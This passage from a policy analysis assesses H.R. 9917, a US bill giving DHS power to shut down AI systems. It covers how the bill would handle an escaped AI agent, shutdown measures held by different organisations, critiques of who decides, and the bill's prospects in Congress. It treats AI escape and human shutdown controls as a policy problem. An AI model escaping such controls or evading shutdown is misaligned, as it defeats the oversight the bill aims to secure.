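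H.R. 9917 is poorly suited to stopping an escaped agent because it gives DHS power only over large AI companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes shutdown measures that range from blocking one IP address to disconnecting a data centre. Different organisations control these measures. Officials would have to find out where an incident started, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and contact whoever could carry it out. For an escaped agent, they might need several measures at once, including some from network operators and cloud companies that the bill does not cover.

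Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would decide, what would go offline and when a shutdown would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to DHS. It specifies what would go offline only by requiring a proportionate response, and its broad definition of losing control leaves officials much discretion over when a shutdown would be justified.

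A clearer law would still be better than the current situation. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which Rozenshtein argues that the June order exposed an enormous federal power over AI with no coherent framework for using it. Officials would keep the export controls they used in June even if Congress rejected H.R. 9917, and passing the bill unchanged would let them choose between those controls and a second power.

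### The bill's chances in Congress

In September, senators from both parties told the Associated Press they did not expect any AI bill to move soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

The November elections improved the bill's long-term prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, but both chambers have very little time left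 to vote. If it does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

The bill would then compete for attention with the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The two bills could coexist, but members disagree over whether federal AI rules should override stricter state laws, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that overrides them.

President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. The threat was general, and H.R. 9917 would give his own administration a new power, so he might treat it differently from other Democratic bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats were in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would probably need four Republican senators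 to reach the 60 votes usually needed to advance a bill.
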